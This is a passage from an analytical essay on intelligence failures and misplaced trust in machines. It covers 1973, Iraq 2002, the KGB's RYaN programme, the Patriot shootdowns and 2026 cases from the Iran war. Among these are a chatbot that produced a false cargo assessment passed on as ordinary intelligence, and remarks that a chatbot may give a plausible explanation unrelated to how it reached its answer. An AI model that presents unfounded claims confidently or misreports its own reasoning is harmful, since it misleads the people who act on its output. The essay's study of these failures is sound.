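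The theory had also recently survived a test. In April 1973, warnings pointed to an Egyptian attack in May. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely, but the army raised its readiness anyway, at a cost of more than ten million dollars. No attack came, which raised Zeira's credibility and hurt that of the people who had urged the alert. It is still unclear whether the alarm was false, because Sadat may have planned an attack and postponed it. Avi Shlaim's *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (1976) points out that if a warning leads an attacker to cancel, the successful prediction looks like a mistake.

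By early October 1973, Egypt and Syria had deployed large forces on both fronts, and King Hussein of Jordan had warned Prime Minister Golda Meir in person. Israeli analysts thought the Egyptian build-up was an exercise and the Syrian one a response to fear of an Israeli attack, which was plausible because Israel had shot down a dozen Syrian aircraft in September. Israel also learned that Egyptian soldiers had permission to break the Ramadan fast. On the night of 4 October, it intercepted a message saying that the Soviet Union was evacuating its advisers' families from Syria. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, later testified that this troubled him because he could not clearly explain it, but he still judged war unlikely.

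Zeira saw the secret listening devices Israel had planted in Egypt as a safeguard against his analysts' mistakes. He told the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, that if his analysts were wrong, "I must get an unambiguous indication that they are wrong" from such sources. But Israel switched the devices on for only a few hours in the days before the war. Several historians say Zeira refused to use them earlier for fear of losing them, which he denied. Israeli leaders were reassured when the devices gave no warning. A device that is off gives no warning whether or not war is coming, so its silence is not evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1).

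On 5 October, military intelligence issued a review that listed many warning signs but still called war unlikely. Five of the six senior analysts covering Egypt and Syria thought by then that war was certain or highly likely, but the political and military leaders who read the review did not know this. Officers in the navy and the northern command had also concluded that an attack was coming, and their views did not reach those leaders either. That night Marwan told the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would begin the next day. Egypt and Syria attacked at two in the afternoon, before Israel had mobilised its reserves. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

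Several errors combined here. Analysts showed confirmation bias by finding a separate, reassuring explanation for each warning sign. They were also under pressure to agree, because Zeira disliked conflicting assessments and his directorate had a near monopoly on telling the government what Arab states would do. Mirror imaging, the assumption that an adversary thinks as you do, also played a part. Defence Minister Moshe Dayan believed that neither superpower wanted war, which suited Israel because, as Shalom (2024) describes, it was content with the status quo. Egypt was not, and Sadat was willing to fight a war he expected to lose militarily if it broke the deadlock.

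Israeli intelligence learned from this failure and then made the opposite mistake. When Sadat flew to Israel in 1977 to begin making peace, military intelligence still thought the visit might be a trick.

### The Iraq estimate of 2002

In November 1990, American analysts judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to having one. It had hidden the programme, and for the next decade analysts were determined not to be deceived again.

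In October 2002, as the United States moved towards invading Iraq, the intelligence agencies produced a joint estimate of its weapons in about three weeks. The *Key Judgments* (2002), its summary, stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and with moderate confidence that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The agencies estimated the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tons, but admitted in the same sentence that they had "little specific information" about it. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no substantial chemical or biological stockpiles and no attempt to revive the nuclear programme after 1991.

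The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq (2005), the product of a presidential inquiry, explains how US intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Almost everything they believed about the laboratories came from an Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. CIA analysts relied on him too heavily because his story fitted what they already believed. Some CIA officers doubted him for months before the war, but their doubts never reached Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who was trying to remove weak claims from his speech to the United Nations. Reports from another source also got into the speech and the agencies' estimate of Iraq's weapons, although the Defense Intelligence Agency already knew that he was a fabricator. The president's daily briefings added to the problem, because repeated reports on one topic seemed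 to confirm each other even when they all came from one source.

The nuclear judgement depended heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium. But the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. Experts at the Department of Energy doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges, although their department agreed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both claims. The Australian Parliament's *Appendix F*, which sets the classified and public versions of the estimate side by side, shows that the public version left out the bureau's dissent.

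How much of this came from political pressure is disputed. The WMD Commission found no case where such pressure had changed a judgement, but it had to rely mainly on the analysts' own accounts, and people do not always notice what has swayed them. It did find a climate in which managers rewarded agreement. An analyst who concluded after the invasion that Curveball was lying said his superiors accused him of "making waves" and then asked him to leave the unit. This kind of pressure was not limited to work on Iraq. In a 2004 survey, 17 per cent of analysts in that unit said some managers made it hard to publish opposing views, compared with 23 per cent across the CIA's analytical branch.

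Robert Jervis, who reviewed the official investigations of the Iraq intelligence failure in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), thought that political pressure explained little, since foreign intelligence services without the same pressure had reached similar conclusions. He thought the analysts' assumptions were reasonable and, at the time, much more plausible than the truth. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, had lied about his programmes and was enduring sanctions he could apparently have ended by proving he had disarmed. Few people could think why a ruler who had disarmed would act this way. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that he did so partly because he wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons.

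Jervis thought that better analysis would have reached the same wrong answer, but with less confidence and with a clear statement that the conclusion rested more on Saddam's past than on new evidence. That might not have satisfied the White House. Jervis observed in *The Limits of Intelligence* (The Wilson Quarterly) that presidents want clear answers, partly to sell their policies and partly so that they can sleep at night.

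### When is it reasonable to trust an old belief?

Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that analysts should not put their beliefs aside when they assess evidence. Most evidence in international politics is ambiguous, and nobody can interpret it without some theory of what the other side is like. A belief that rests on years of evidence should also survive one report that doesn't fit, just as scientists who get an impossible reading check the instrument before they give up the theory.

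By Bayes' rule, if the odds of war are 1 to 1,000 and a report arrives that is ten times more probable if war is coming, the odds rise to only 1 to 100. An analyst who says that the report probably has an innocent explanation is right. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* uses similar grounds to defend the Concept, Israeli intelligence's assumption that Egypt would not attack until it could counter Israel's air force. It treats the Concept as a working assumption of the kind every government needs.

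Interpreting evidence in light of an existing belief becomes irrational when the evidence can no longer change the belief, or when evidence that doesn't support the belief makes analysts more confident in it. The three cases suggest several ways to tell when this is happening.

One check is to ask what the analyst would have concluded from the opposite observation. Iraq would have said the tubes were for rockets even if it wanted them for centrifuges, so its statement had a likelihood ratio of about 1. Analysts could reasonably ignore the statement, but not count it in favour of centrifuges, as they did when they called it a cover story. The WMD Commission wrote that they had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved". The tubes' match with the declared rockets was evidence against centrifuges, because it would be an odd coincidence if the tubes were for centrifuges.

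Analysts can also miss a threat by dismissing weak signs one at a time. Suppose that ten signs arrive over ten days, each twice as likely if war is coming as if it is not. Together they multiply the odds of war by 1,024, so odds of 1 to 1,000 become about even. An analyst who explains away each sign on the day it arrives, and starts the next morning at 1 to 1,000 again, will never notice. This calculation assumes that the signs are independent, and many of those in October 1973 were not. A single large exercise would explain the tanks, the bridging equipment and the radio traffic, so the three together were only slightly stronger evidence than one alone. But an exercise in Egypt would not explain why Soviet families were leaving Syria.

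Analysts can also count a belief twice, by using it to judge a source credible and then treating the source's story as further evidence for it. It was reasonable for CIA analysts to find Curveball more credible because his story fitted what they already believed about Iraq. But his story then gave them little reason to be more confident in those beliefs.

Finally, an analyst can check whether the reasons for a belief still hold. The Concept came from good reporting about what Sadat wanted before 1972. In October 1973, analysts judged every sign against that old aim instead of asking whether he still had it. Jervis's argument justifies keeping a well-supported belief, but the evidence for it can go out of date.

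These tests are hard to apply because an analyst under pressure can nearly always find a reason why a sign is redundant or a source is sound, and some of those reasons will be correct.

### Hindsight and inevitable failure

Readers of these histories know how they ended, which makes the mistakes look more obvious than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in a 1975 experiment. Participants read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Those who were not told the result gave a British victory about a 34 per cent chance, while those who were told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent from the same account. Another group, falsely told that the Gurkhas had won, gave a Gurkha victory 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among those told no outcome.

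Participants also changed their minds about which facts in the account mattered. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they didn't, and they still overestimated how much they would have foreseen. This hindsight bias affects Wohlstetter's distinction between signals and noise, because calling a clue a signal requires knowing what happened. Historians of surprise attacks also seldom collect the warnings that analysts were right to dismiss. A fair test of the Israeli analysts would include every Egyptian build-up that they had correctly called an exercise.

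Richard Betts, whose article on warning systems described the trade-off between misses and false alarms, also argued that some intelligence failures are inevitable. He reasoned that evidence about intentions will always be ambiguous, leaders have too little time to weigh it, and each reform has drawbacks. For example, a government that responds to a miss by listening to every dissenter will get more false alarms, while requiring agreement before acting will lead to more misses. Betts thought that the worst mistakes usually came from the leaders who used intelligence rather than from the people who collected it or wrote it up.

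Betts is persuasive about the long run, and the swing from underestimating Iraq in 1990 to overestimating it in 2002 fits his argument. But that doesn't mean every failure was unavoidable. An Israeli official could have told Meir that five of six senior analysts disagreed with the official line, and a CIA manager could have told Powell about the doubts over Curveball. Neither step required knowing the future. The WMD Commission called hindsight an occupational hazard of such inquiries, but still concluded that the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more candid about what they did not know.

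### What might a model have concluded?

Suppose the analysts had been able to give a modern model their reports and a record of the adversary's past behaviour. What follows is inference from how such models work, because a direct test is hard to run. Today's language models were trained on books that describe how all three cases ended, so asking one whether Japan will attack Pearl Harbor would mostly measure hindsight.

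A statistical model provides a partial test for Pearl Harbor. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) tried to reconstruct what American naval planners believed in late November 1941. Their model divided the Pacific into triangles and estimated every twelve hours where the Japanese carriers might be. It started with the carriers at Sasebo, Japan, where Navy intelligence had placed them, and treated each further half-day of radio silence as evidence of their location, because a fleet in home waters or the open ocean was more likely to be silent than one near Japan's island bases. Analysts at the time had reported that the silence was no sign of movement.

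The model still ranked the danger much as the Navy did. It gave Manila about an 86 per cent chance of being the carriers' next target and Oahu, the Hawaiian island where Pearl Harbor lies, about 10 per cent. Even on 6 December, it put the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week at only 2.5 per cent. It nevertheless recommended an alert on 2 December, because Blum and Paté-Cornell had treated an unexpected attack there as 100,000 times as bad as an alert. They called the exercise "entirely illustrative", and the alert depends strongly on that ratio. With such a low threshold for an alert, Hawaii might have been on alert for much of 1941, and repeated false alarms make people less attentive. They also had to add Oahu to the list of targets themselves, because the Army analysis they started from did not mention Hawaii and the model can assess only the targets on its list.

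A language model summarising the 1941 reports would probably have put South-East Asia first, because most of the reports were about it. The summary might also have included Japan's surprise attack on a fleet in harbour at the start of its 1904 war with Russia, but an admiral might not have paid attention to that line.

Whether a machine would have judged the threat better in October 1973 probably depends on its training data. A language model trained on Israeli intelligence reports would have learned the Concept, because the people who wrote the reports believed it, and would have fluently explained the build-up as an exercise. A model that scored troop movements against earlier build-ups would also have started from a low probability of attack, because none of those since 1967 had led to a major attack across the canal. It might still have flagged October as unusual, because Egypt and Syria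 were deploying together and Soviet families were leaving. This is the case in which a machine had the best chance of helping, partly through clerical work. A system that held every unit's reports could have shown Meir that the navy and the northern command disagreed with Zeira. It would also have recorded silence from the listening devices, and might have counted that as evidence against an attack unless somebody had entered that the devices were switched off.

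Iraq's past behaviour was misleading. Saddam had built, used and hidden chemical weapons, so a model trained on that record would almost certainly have concluded that he still had some. If it counted each of Curveball's many reports separately, it might have been surer than the analysts. A system that tracked sources could have shown that the reports came from one man, but only if the agencies had labelled them properly. A model could also have matched the tubes to the rockets in Iraq's 1996 declaration within seconds. So it would probably have done better than most agencies on the tubes, but no better on the chemical and biological weapons, where the agencies had been most confident.

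## How can a machine-made assessment mislead a whole organisation?

In the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, had its officers abroad look for signs of a coming nuclear attack, and developed a computer model to score the balance of power with the United States. Two more recent cases come from the American war with Iran in 2026. A report written with the help of AI nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship, and American missiles hit a school that a database listed as a military site. In each case people gave an assessment more weight as it passed through an institution, although nobody had added any evidence.

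### RYaN and the demand for signs of war

Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced the search at a closed conference of intelligence officers in May 1981. Its name, RYaN, comes from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. The CIA (1997) traced the programme partly to memories of June 1941, when Hitler's invasion surprised the Soviet Union. Soviet military intelligence and the KGB's foreign arm carried out the search. Vladimir Kryuchkov, who led the foreign arm, told key subordinates that they had to prevent a surprise American attack.

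In February 1983 the KGB's London station received a list of things to watch for. Oleg Gordievsky, an officer there who was secretly working for Britain, later published it with the historian Christopher Andrew. Officers had to count the lighted windows and parked cars at government buildings outside working hours, follow the movements of senior officials, and find out whether blood donors were being paid more, although British donors were not paid.

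Most of these items have some logic behind them. A defence ministry planning a war probably keeps its lights on later than usual. But lights also stay on late before a budget or while the cleaners are in, so a lit window is only very slightly more likely if war is coming. An officer ordered to report lit windows will find some every month, and without counts from earlier, quieter years, nobody in Moscow could tell whether his number was high.

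Adding up many weak signs can make them look like strong evidence. Suppose a scoring system gives each of 20 signs a likelihood ratio of 1.2 when the true ratio is 1. The odds of an attack then come out about 38 times too high, so odds of 1 to 1,000 become about 1 to 26.

Gordievsky and Andrew describe a vicious circle. Stations passed on alarming details that their own officers didn't believe, because Moscow required them, and Moscow then grew more alarmed and asked for more. The CIA likewise found that the KGB had dropped its usual caution in collecting warning signs and had relied heavily on East German intelligence to meet the demand. Much of the detail about London depends on Gordievsky's own account. But the circle could continue even if every officer were honest, because an officer who truthfully answered every question on the list would still send only the facts that Moscow thought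 alarming.

The fullest American account of the KGB's computer program is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was declassified in 2015. According to the board, a special KGB unit ran the program to "objectively measure the correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power, and to show when Soviet strength had fallen so far that a pre-emptive attack on the West might be justified. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes a passage that puts the program's database at "over 40,000 weighted elements". The program scored Soviet power relative to American power, which was set at 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 or above and regarded 40 as the critical minimum. By 1984 the score had dropped to 45.

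The score was less objective than the word "objectively" suggests. The staff who designed the scale chose the 40,000 elements, weighted them, and decided that 60 was safe and 40 was not, so a score of 45 reflected their fears as well as measurements. The score also measured capability, so it could fall because the Soviet economy was stagnating, without any decision in Washington. Only someone who already assumed that the United States would attack once it was strong enough could read it as a forecast of attack, and that assumption was the reason for the programme.

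### Did the Able Archer exercise bring real danger?

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the script, Soviet forces had crossed into West Germany on 4 November using chemical weapons. NATO would respond with chemical weapons and then with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe. RYaN's designers feared such exercises because they could hide preparations for a real attack.

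After reading hundreds of documents and holding more than 75 interviews, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the fear was genuine. During the exercise, the Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert and took other steps that Western observers had seen only in real crises. The board concluded that Soviet leaders thought an American first strike was becoming more likely, perhaps under cover of an exercise, and that the United States might have inadvertently put relations "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), which fought for twelve years to get the review released, took it as proof that the war scare was real.

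Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, drew on the archives of former Warsaw Pact states and reached the opposite conclusion. He found that RYaN in 1983 was "little more than a fledgling research and development project", and remained one for years, so it could not have sounded the alarm. He also quotes Andropov telling the head of the East German secret police in July 1981, two months after announcing RYaN, that the Americans were preparing for war but weren't willing to start one: "They are not building factories and palaces in order to destroy them."

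The two sides partly answer different questions, since Soviet leaders could have feared American intentions for years without coming close to a launch in November 1983. The alert of the air forces is weak evidence that they came close, because a cautious general would order it during a large NATO exercise whether or not he expected an attack. Andropov's remark is stronger evidence, though he made it two years before the exercise. In June 1983 he also told the former American ambassador Averell Harriman that war might come through miscalculation. By November he was ill, and the tensions that surrounded Petrov's alarm in September had not eased. Overall, the evidence supports a real and lasting fear, but gives little reason to think that Soviet leaders considered striking first during the exercise.

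The board wrote that the Soviets were "highly dependent" on the computer model during the war scare, while Miles describes a system that barely worked. His evidence is probably better, because it comes from the files of services that took part, whereas the board had to rely largely on intelligence reporting and defectors. If he is right, any danger in 1983 came from the assumption behind RYaN and the reports it called for, and hardly at all from the computer's score.

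American analysts also made an error, without any computer. In May and August 1984, two joint estimates stated that the agencies "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board found that the analysts had known very little about how the Kremlin made decisions and had explained away the facts that didn't fit. It wanted them to set out each plausible interpretation with a rough probability and the consequences of wrongly rejecting it. If Miles is right about 1983, the analysts may have reached a true conclusion, but they still had no grounds for so much confidence in it.

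### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, describes a near miss during the Iran war. An intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme had circulated across the American military that spring.

According to CNN reporting recounted by Ynetnews, an analyst in US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's cargo manifest, which had come from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

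Officers who received the report treated it as ordinary intelligence. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that four sources told CNN the military moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely. They discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and they called off the interception.

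The two uses of AI did different kinds of damage. The chatbot's first answer was false, but it was only on one analyst's screen, where a colleague would have known at once that it came from a chatbot. The second use hid where the answer came from. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the finished product as "formatted like any other".

The claim also fitted what its readers expected. The United States had gone to war vowing to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, so a shipment of nuclear components was the sort of thing officers were looking for.

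CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government one. The difference may be small, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation, or whether the analyst knew of the mistake. Nobody has explained what prompted the closer look that caught the error. If it was a routine check, the system worked, though late, but if it was one officer's suspicion, the next false report may get through. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific special operations headquarters answered CNN's questions.

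Many outlets have retold the story, but they all depend on CNN's anonymous sources, so their articles add no evidence. Four people gave similar accounts, which is some reassurance, though they may have heard about the episode from one another.

In one source's opinion, the report "almost started a war", but an earlier case gives some reason to doubt this. In 1993 American officials claimed that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship bound for Iran, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons. The ship waited at sea for weeks before inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. The Chinese government angrily demanded an apology, which Washington refused, but there was no fighting. In 2026, however, armed Americans would have boarded in the middle of a war, with less time for diplomats to intervene. That would probably have caused a serious diplomatic crisis, and it could have led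 to shooting.

The *Yinhe* claim came from human sources and analysts, and it was just as wrong. Acting on it took far longer, so Beijing had time to deny it and both governments had time to arrange an inspection. One of CNN's sources said "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster". Others said similar errors had happened before, and that the military had no single rule for checking AI-generated information before using it in operations. By then the Pentagon was urging all its staff to use such tools, and it counted more than 1.3 million users of its own AI platform within five months.

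### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The mistake was about what a building was, which is easier to determine than whether an enemy is about to attack. The staff had years of satellite pictures to check, so the case shows how an old assessment can go uncorrected even when the evidence against it is plain.

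The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that an American analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main database that targeting staff used. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that staff reviewed the building again in later years and still didn't update that database. The military therefore had the correct information for more than six years, but in a system where the people choosing targets would not see it.

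As the war approached, staff fed the old entry into Maven along with other potential targets, and it came out among the recommended strikes for the first day. Sorting a list of targets had once taken hours, but before this attack much of that work took several minutes. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told reporters that some people at Central Command had relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The investigators could not say why those people expected this.

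Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people who know its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contract provides. Maven was not looking for outdated entries, and staff who believed it was had less reason to look for them themselves.

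The Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm could have provided another check, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut them by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine. A review might not have caught the mistake, but the specialists' job included mapping the civilians around a target, and the school had a painted playground that was easy to see.

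The number of targets made careful checking harder still. American forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. If ten people had divided those targets among themselves and spent an hour on each, they would have needed more than 100 hours.

How much AI contributed is still disputed. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officers and others familiar with the campaign blamed people. Much of the later evidence fits that view. The false entry was years old, people had failed to correct it, and nobody has produced evidence that Maven malfunctioned. But the finding about over-reliance is also about people, who left out a check because they thought a machine was doing it. It is still unclear whether an AI model ranked the school as a good target or Maven merely passed the entry along, and whether anyone looked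 at a recent picture of the building before approving the strike.

The Pentagon's report might answer both. Officials said in late September that it had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had not released it. Admiral Cooper, whose command carried out the strike and who ordered the investigation, had promised Congress transparency in May. The accounts so far come from officials who spoke anonymously and said they could share only part of what they knew.

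The newest official findings are from the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, which concluded in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure went beyond negligence. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports. The mission's conclusions are not binding, and they do not establish how much of the failure was due to the software.

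After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would rule it out, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. Whether they would have saved the school depends on which data they can read. A program that searches only the data inside Maven would not have found the 2019 note, which was stored elsewhere. One that compared recent satellite images with the database might well have detected the walls and the football pitch. Palantir hasn't said publicly which of these the new functions do. The functions also give staff more reason to leave checking to the machine, which is safe only if someone tells them what it doesn't check.

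### What drops out at each handover

Intelligence officers use the word "provenance" for the record of where a claim came from. In the ship case, the provenance disappeared when the analyst reformatted the chatbot's answer. At Minab, the entry still described the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility after the evidence for that description was out of date.

Uncertainty disappears in a similar way when reports are summarised. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst is 80 per cent sure that a line on a manifest refers to a certain alloy. If it does, she is 80 per cent sure the alloy is for centrifuges, and if that is true, 80 per cent sure the centrifuges are for a weapons programme. The chance that all three are true is about 51 per cent. If the colleague who summarises each step writes "is" instead of "probably is", a commander reads that the ship is carrying parts for nuclear weapons,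 even though nobody has lied.

A familiar format then makes the result look checked. For most of the history of intelligence, readers could fairly assume it had been, because whoever filled in a standard report had usually read the sources to do it. A language model can fill in the same fields within seconds, whatever the quality of the material, so the format is now much weaker evidence of the work behind it. Even an officer who has read such reports for twenty years can't tell from the page whether that work was done.

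People working without AI lose the same information. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA officers had meant to destroy a Yugoslav arms agency but had worked out its location wrongly from maps. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. One intelligence officer voiced doubts, but they never reached anyone who stopped the strike. What happened at Minab was very similar, including the outdated database and the lost warning. The embassy strike was also the only one the CIA proposed in that war, so a shortage of time for each target can't be the whole explanation.

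AI seems to make such errors easier to make and harder to trace. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford and used to be an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating (*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, 2026) that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't pass on the uncertainty in their data or ask where it came from. With AI, she said, it is much easier to be confident and much harder to see the source. An officer who doubts a report can still telephone its author, as SAC rang NORAD in June 1980. But an author who got the claim from a chatbot may be unable to explain it, and the chatbot may give a plausible reason that played no part in its first reply.

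Software could also keep track of sources better than people do. A program can attach a list of every document it opened to each sentence it writes, which a tired analyst will not do. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the ship report carried such a record. At Minab the analyst did write the warning down, and a link between two databases would have helped more than another summary.

These cases can't show whether AI-assisted reports go wrong more often than reports made without AI, because they became public when they went wrong or nearly did. Nobody has published the number of AI-assisted reports that turned out to be right, or a comparable error rate for human analysts. Schneider's judgement is plausible, but it is based on experience rather than measurement.

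A false report can also be mistaken for separate evidence of its own claims, a problem intelligence officers call circular reporting. The ship report went out across the military in the format of ordinary intelligence. If copies remain in the databases that chatbots search, another analyst who asks about Chinese shipments to Iran may get an answer that cites it. Officials cancelled the boarding, but it is unclear from CNN's account whether anyone recalled the report.

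## Do people trust machine advice too much or too little?

Officials who investigated the Minab strike found that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven. Nobody investigates cases in which an officer ignores a correct warning and no harm follows. In experiments, researchers can count both kinds of mistake because they know the right answer and decide when the machine will be wrong.

Automation bias means trusting a machine more than its accuracy warrants. It produces errors of commission, when someone acts on wrong advice, such as a general who mobilises because software has mistaken an exercise for an invasion. It also produces errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert, such as a general who ignores tanks gathering at the border because the warning display is blank. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output when it is better than one's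 own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship whose crew rejected a correct identification by its combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

The same person can trust machine advice both too much and too little. Suppose software is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an officer who can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones accepts 60 of its answers. On average, she will accept 12 wrong answers and reject 32 right ones. If she trusts the software more and accepts 90, she will reject only 8 right answers but accept 18 wrong ones. Trusting it more or less trades one error for the other. To make fewer of both, she has to get better at spotting which answers are wrong.

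Psychologists have found both distrust of algorithms and a preference for their advice. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often chose human forecasts instead, even though the algorithm's were better. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that ordinary participants gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. But in one of the experiments, American national security professionals discounted the algorithm's advice, which made their forecasts less accurate.

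### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The batteries were there to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

On the night of 22 March, a Patriot crew in Kuwait saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, so they fired. The target was a British Tornado returning to base, and both men aboard died.

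According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The US Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

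Trust in the software was only one of many causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world, including many that Iraq did not have. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without its crew knowing. The battery had not loaded the codes for another identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The battery's crew therefore had very little evidence with which to check the symbol on their screen.

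Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before a launch, but about ten days later this precaution failed too. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the incident from the viewpoint of an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile on the Patriot display. An officer at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, killing Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

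An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight. White's father, who had been a combat pilot in Vietnam, said he did not hold "these young men" responsible (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

Neither shootdown clearly fits the usual picture of automation bias, in which a person defers to a machine against better evidence. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little other evidence and were following their training. Kahn and colleagues argue that when procedures tell people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation that wrote them. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* uses Patriot as its case of bias in policies and procedures. The battalion officer in the F/A-18 case wasn't deferring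 to the software. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure, and so gave an order to fire without meaning to.

The Army's trust in the system had grown over more than a decade. One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode had inherited its logic from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would have been a threat. Hawley's early studies suggested that this mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. Then Patriot appeared to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. Hawley advised caution in 1992 but, by his own account, without effect. After the shootdowns, a general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes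 of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, thought the automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but the crews faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions in 30 days, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles. The board judged that the batteries certainly stopped eight and probably stopped the ninth. They also hit two aircraft. That is only about one for every 20,000 flights, but it means that 2 of the 11 targets they engaged, or 18 per cent, were friendly. A crew that ignored the base rate, meaning how rare missiles were compared with friendly flights, would have trusted each alarm too much. The board recommended giving operators more control.

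### Identifying aircraft with a fallible adviser

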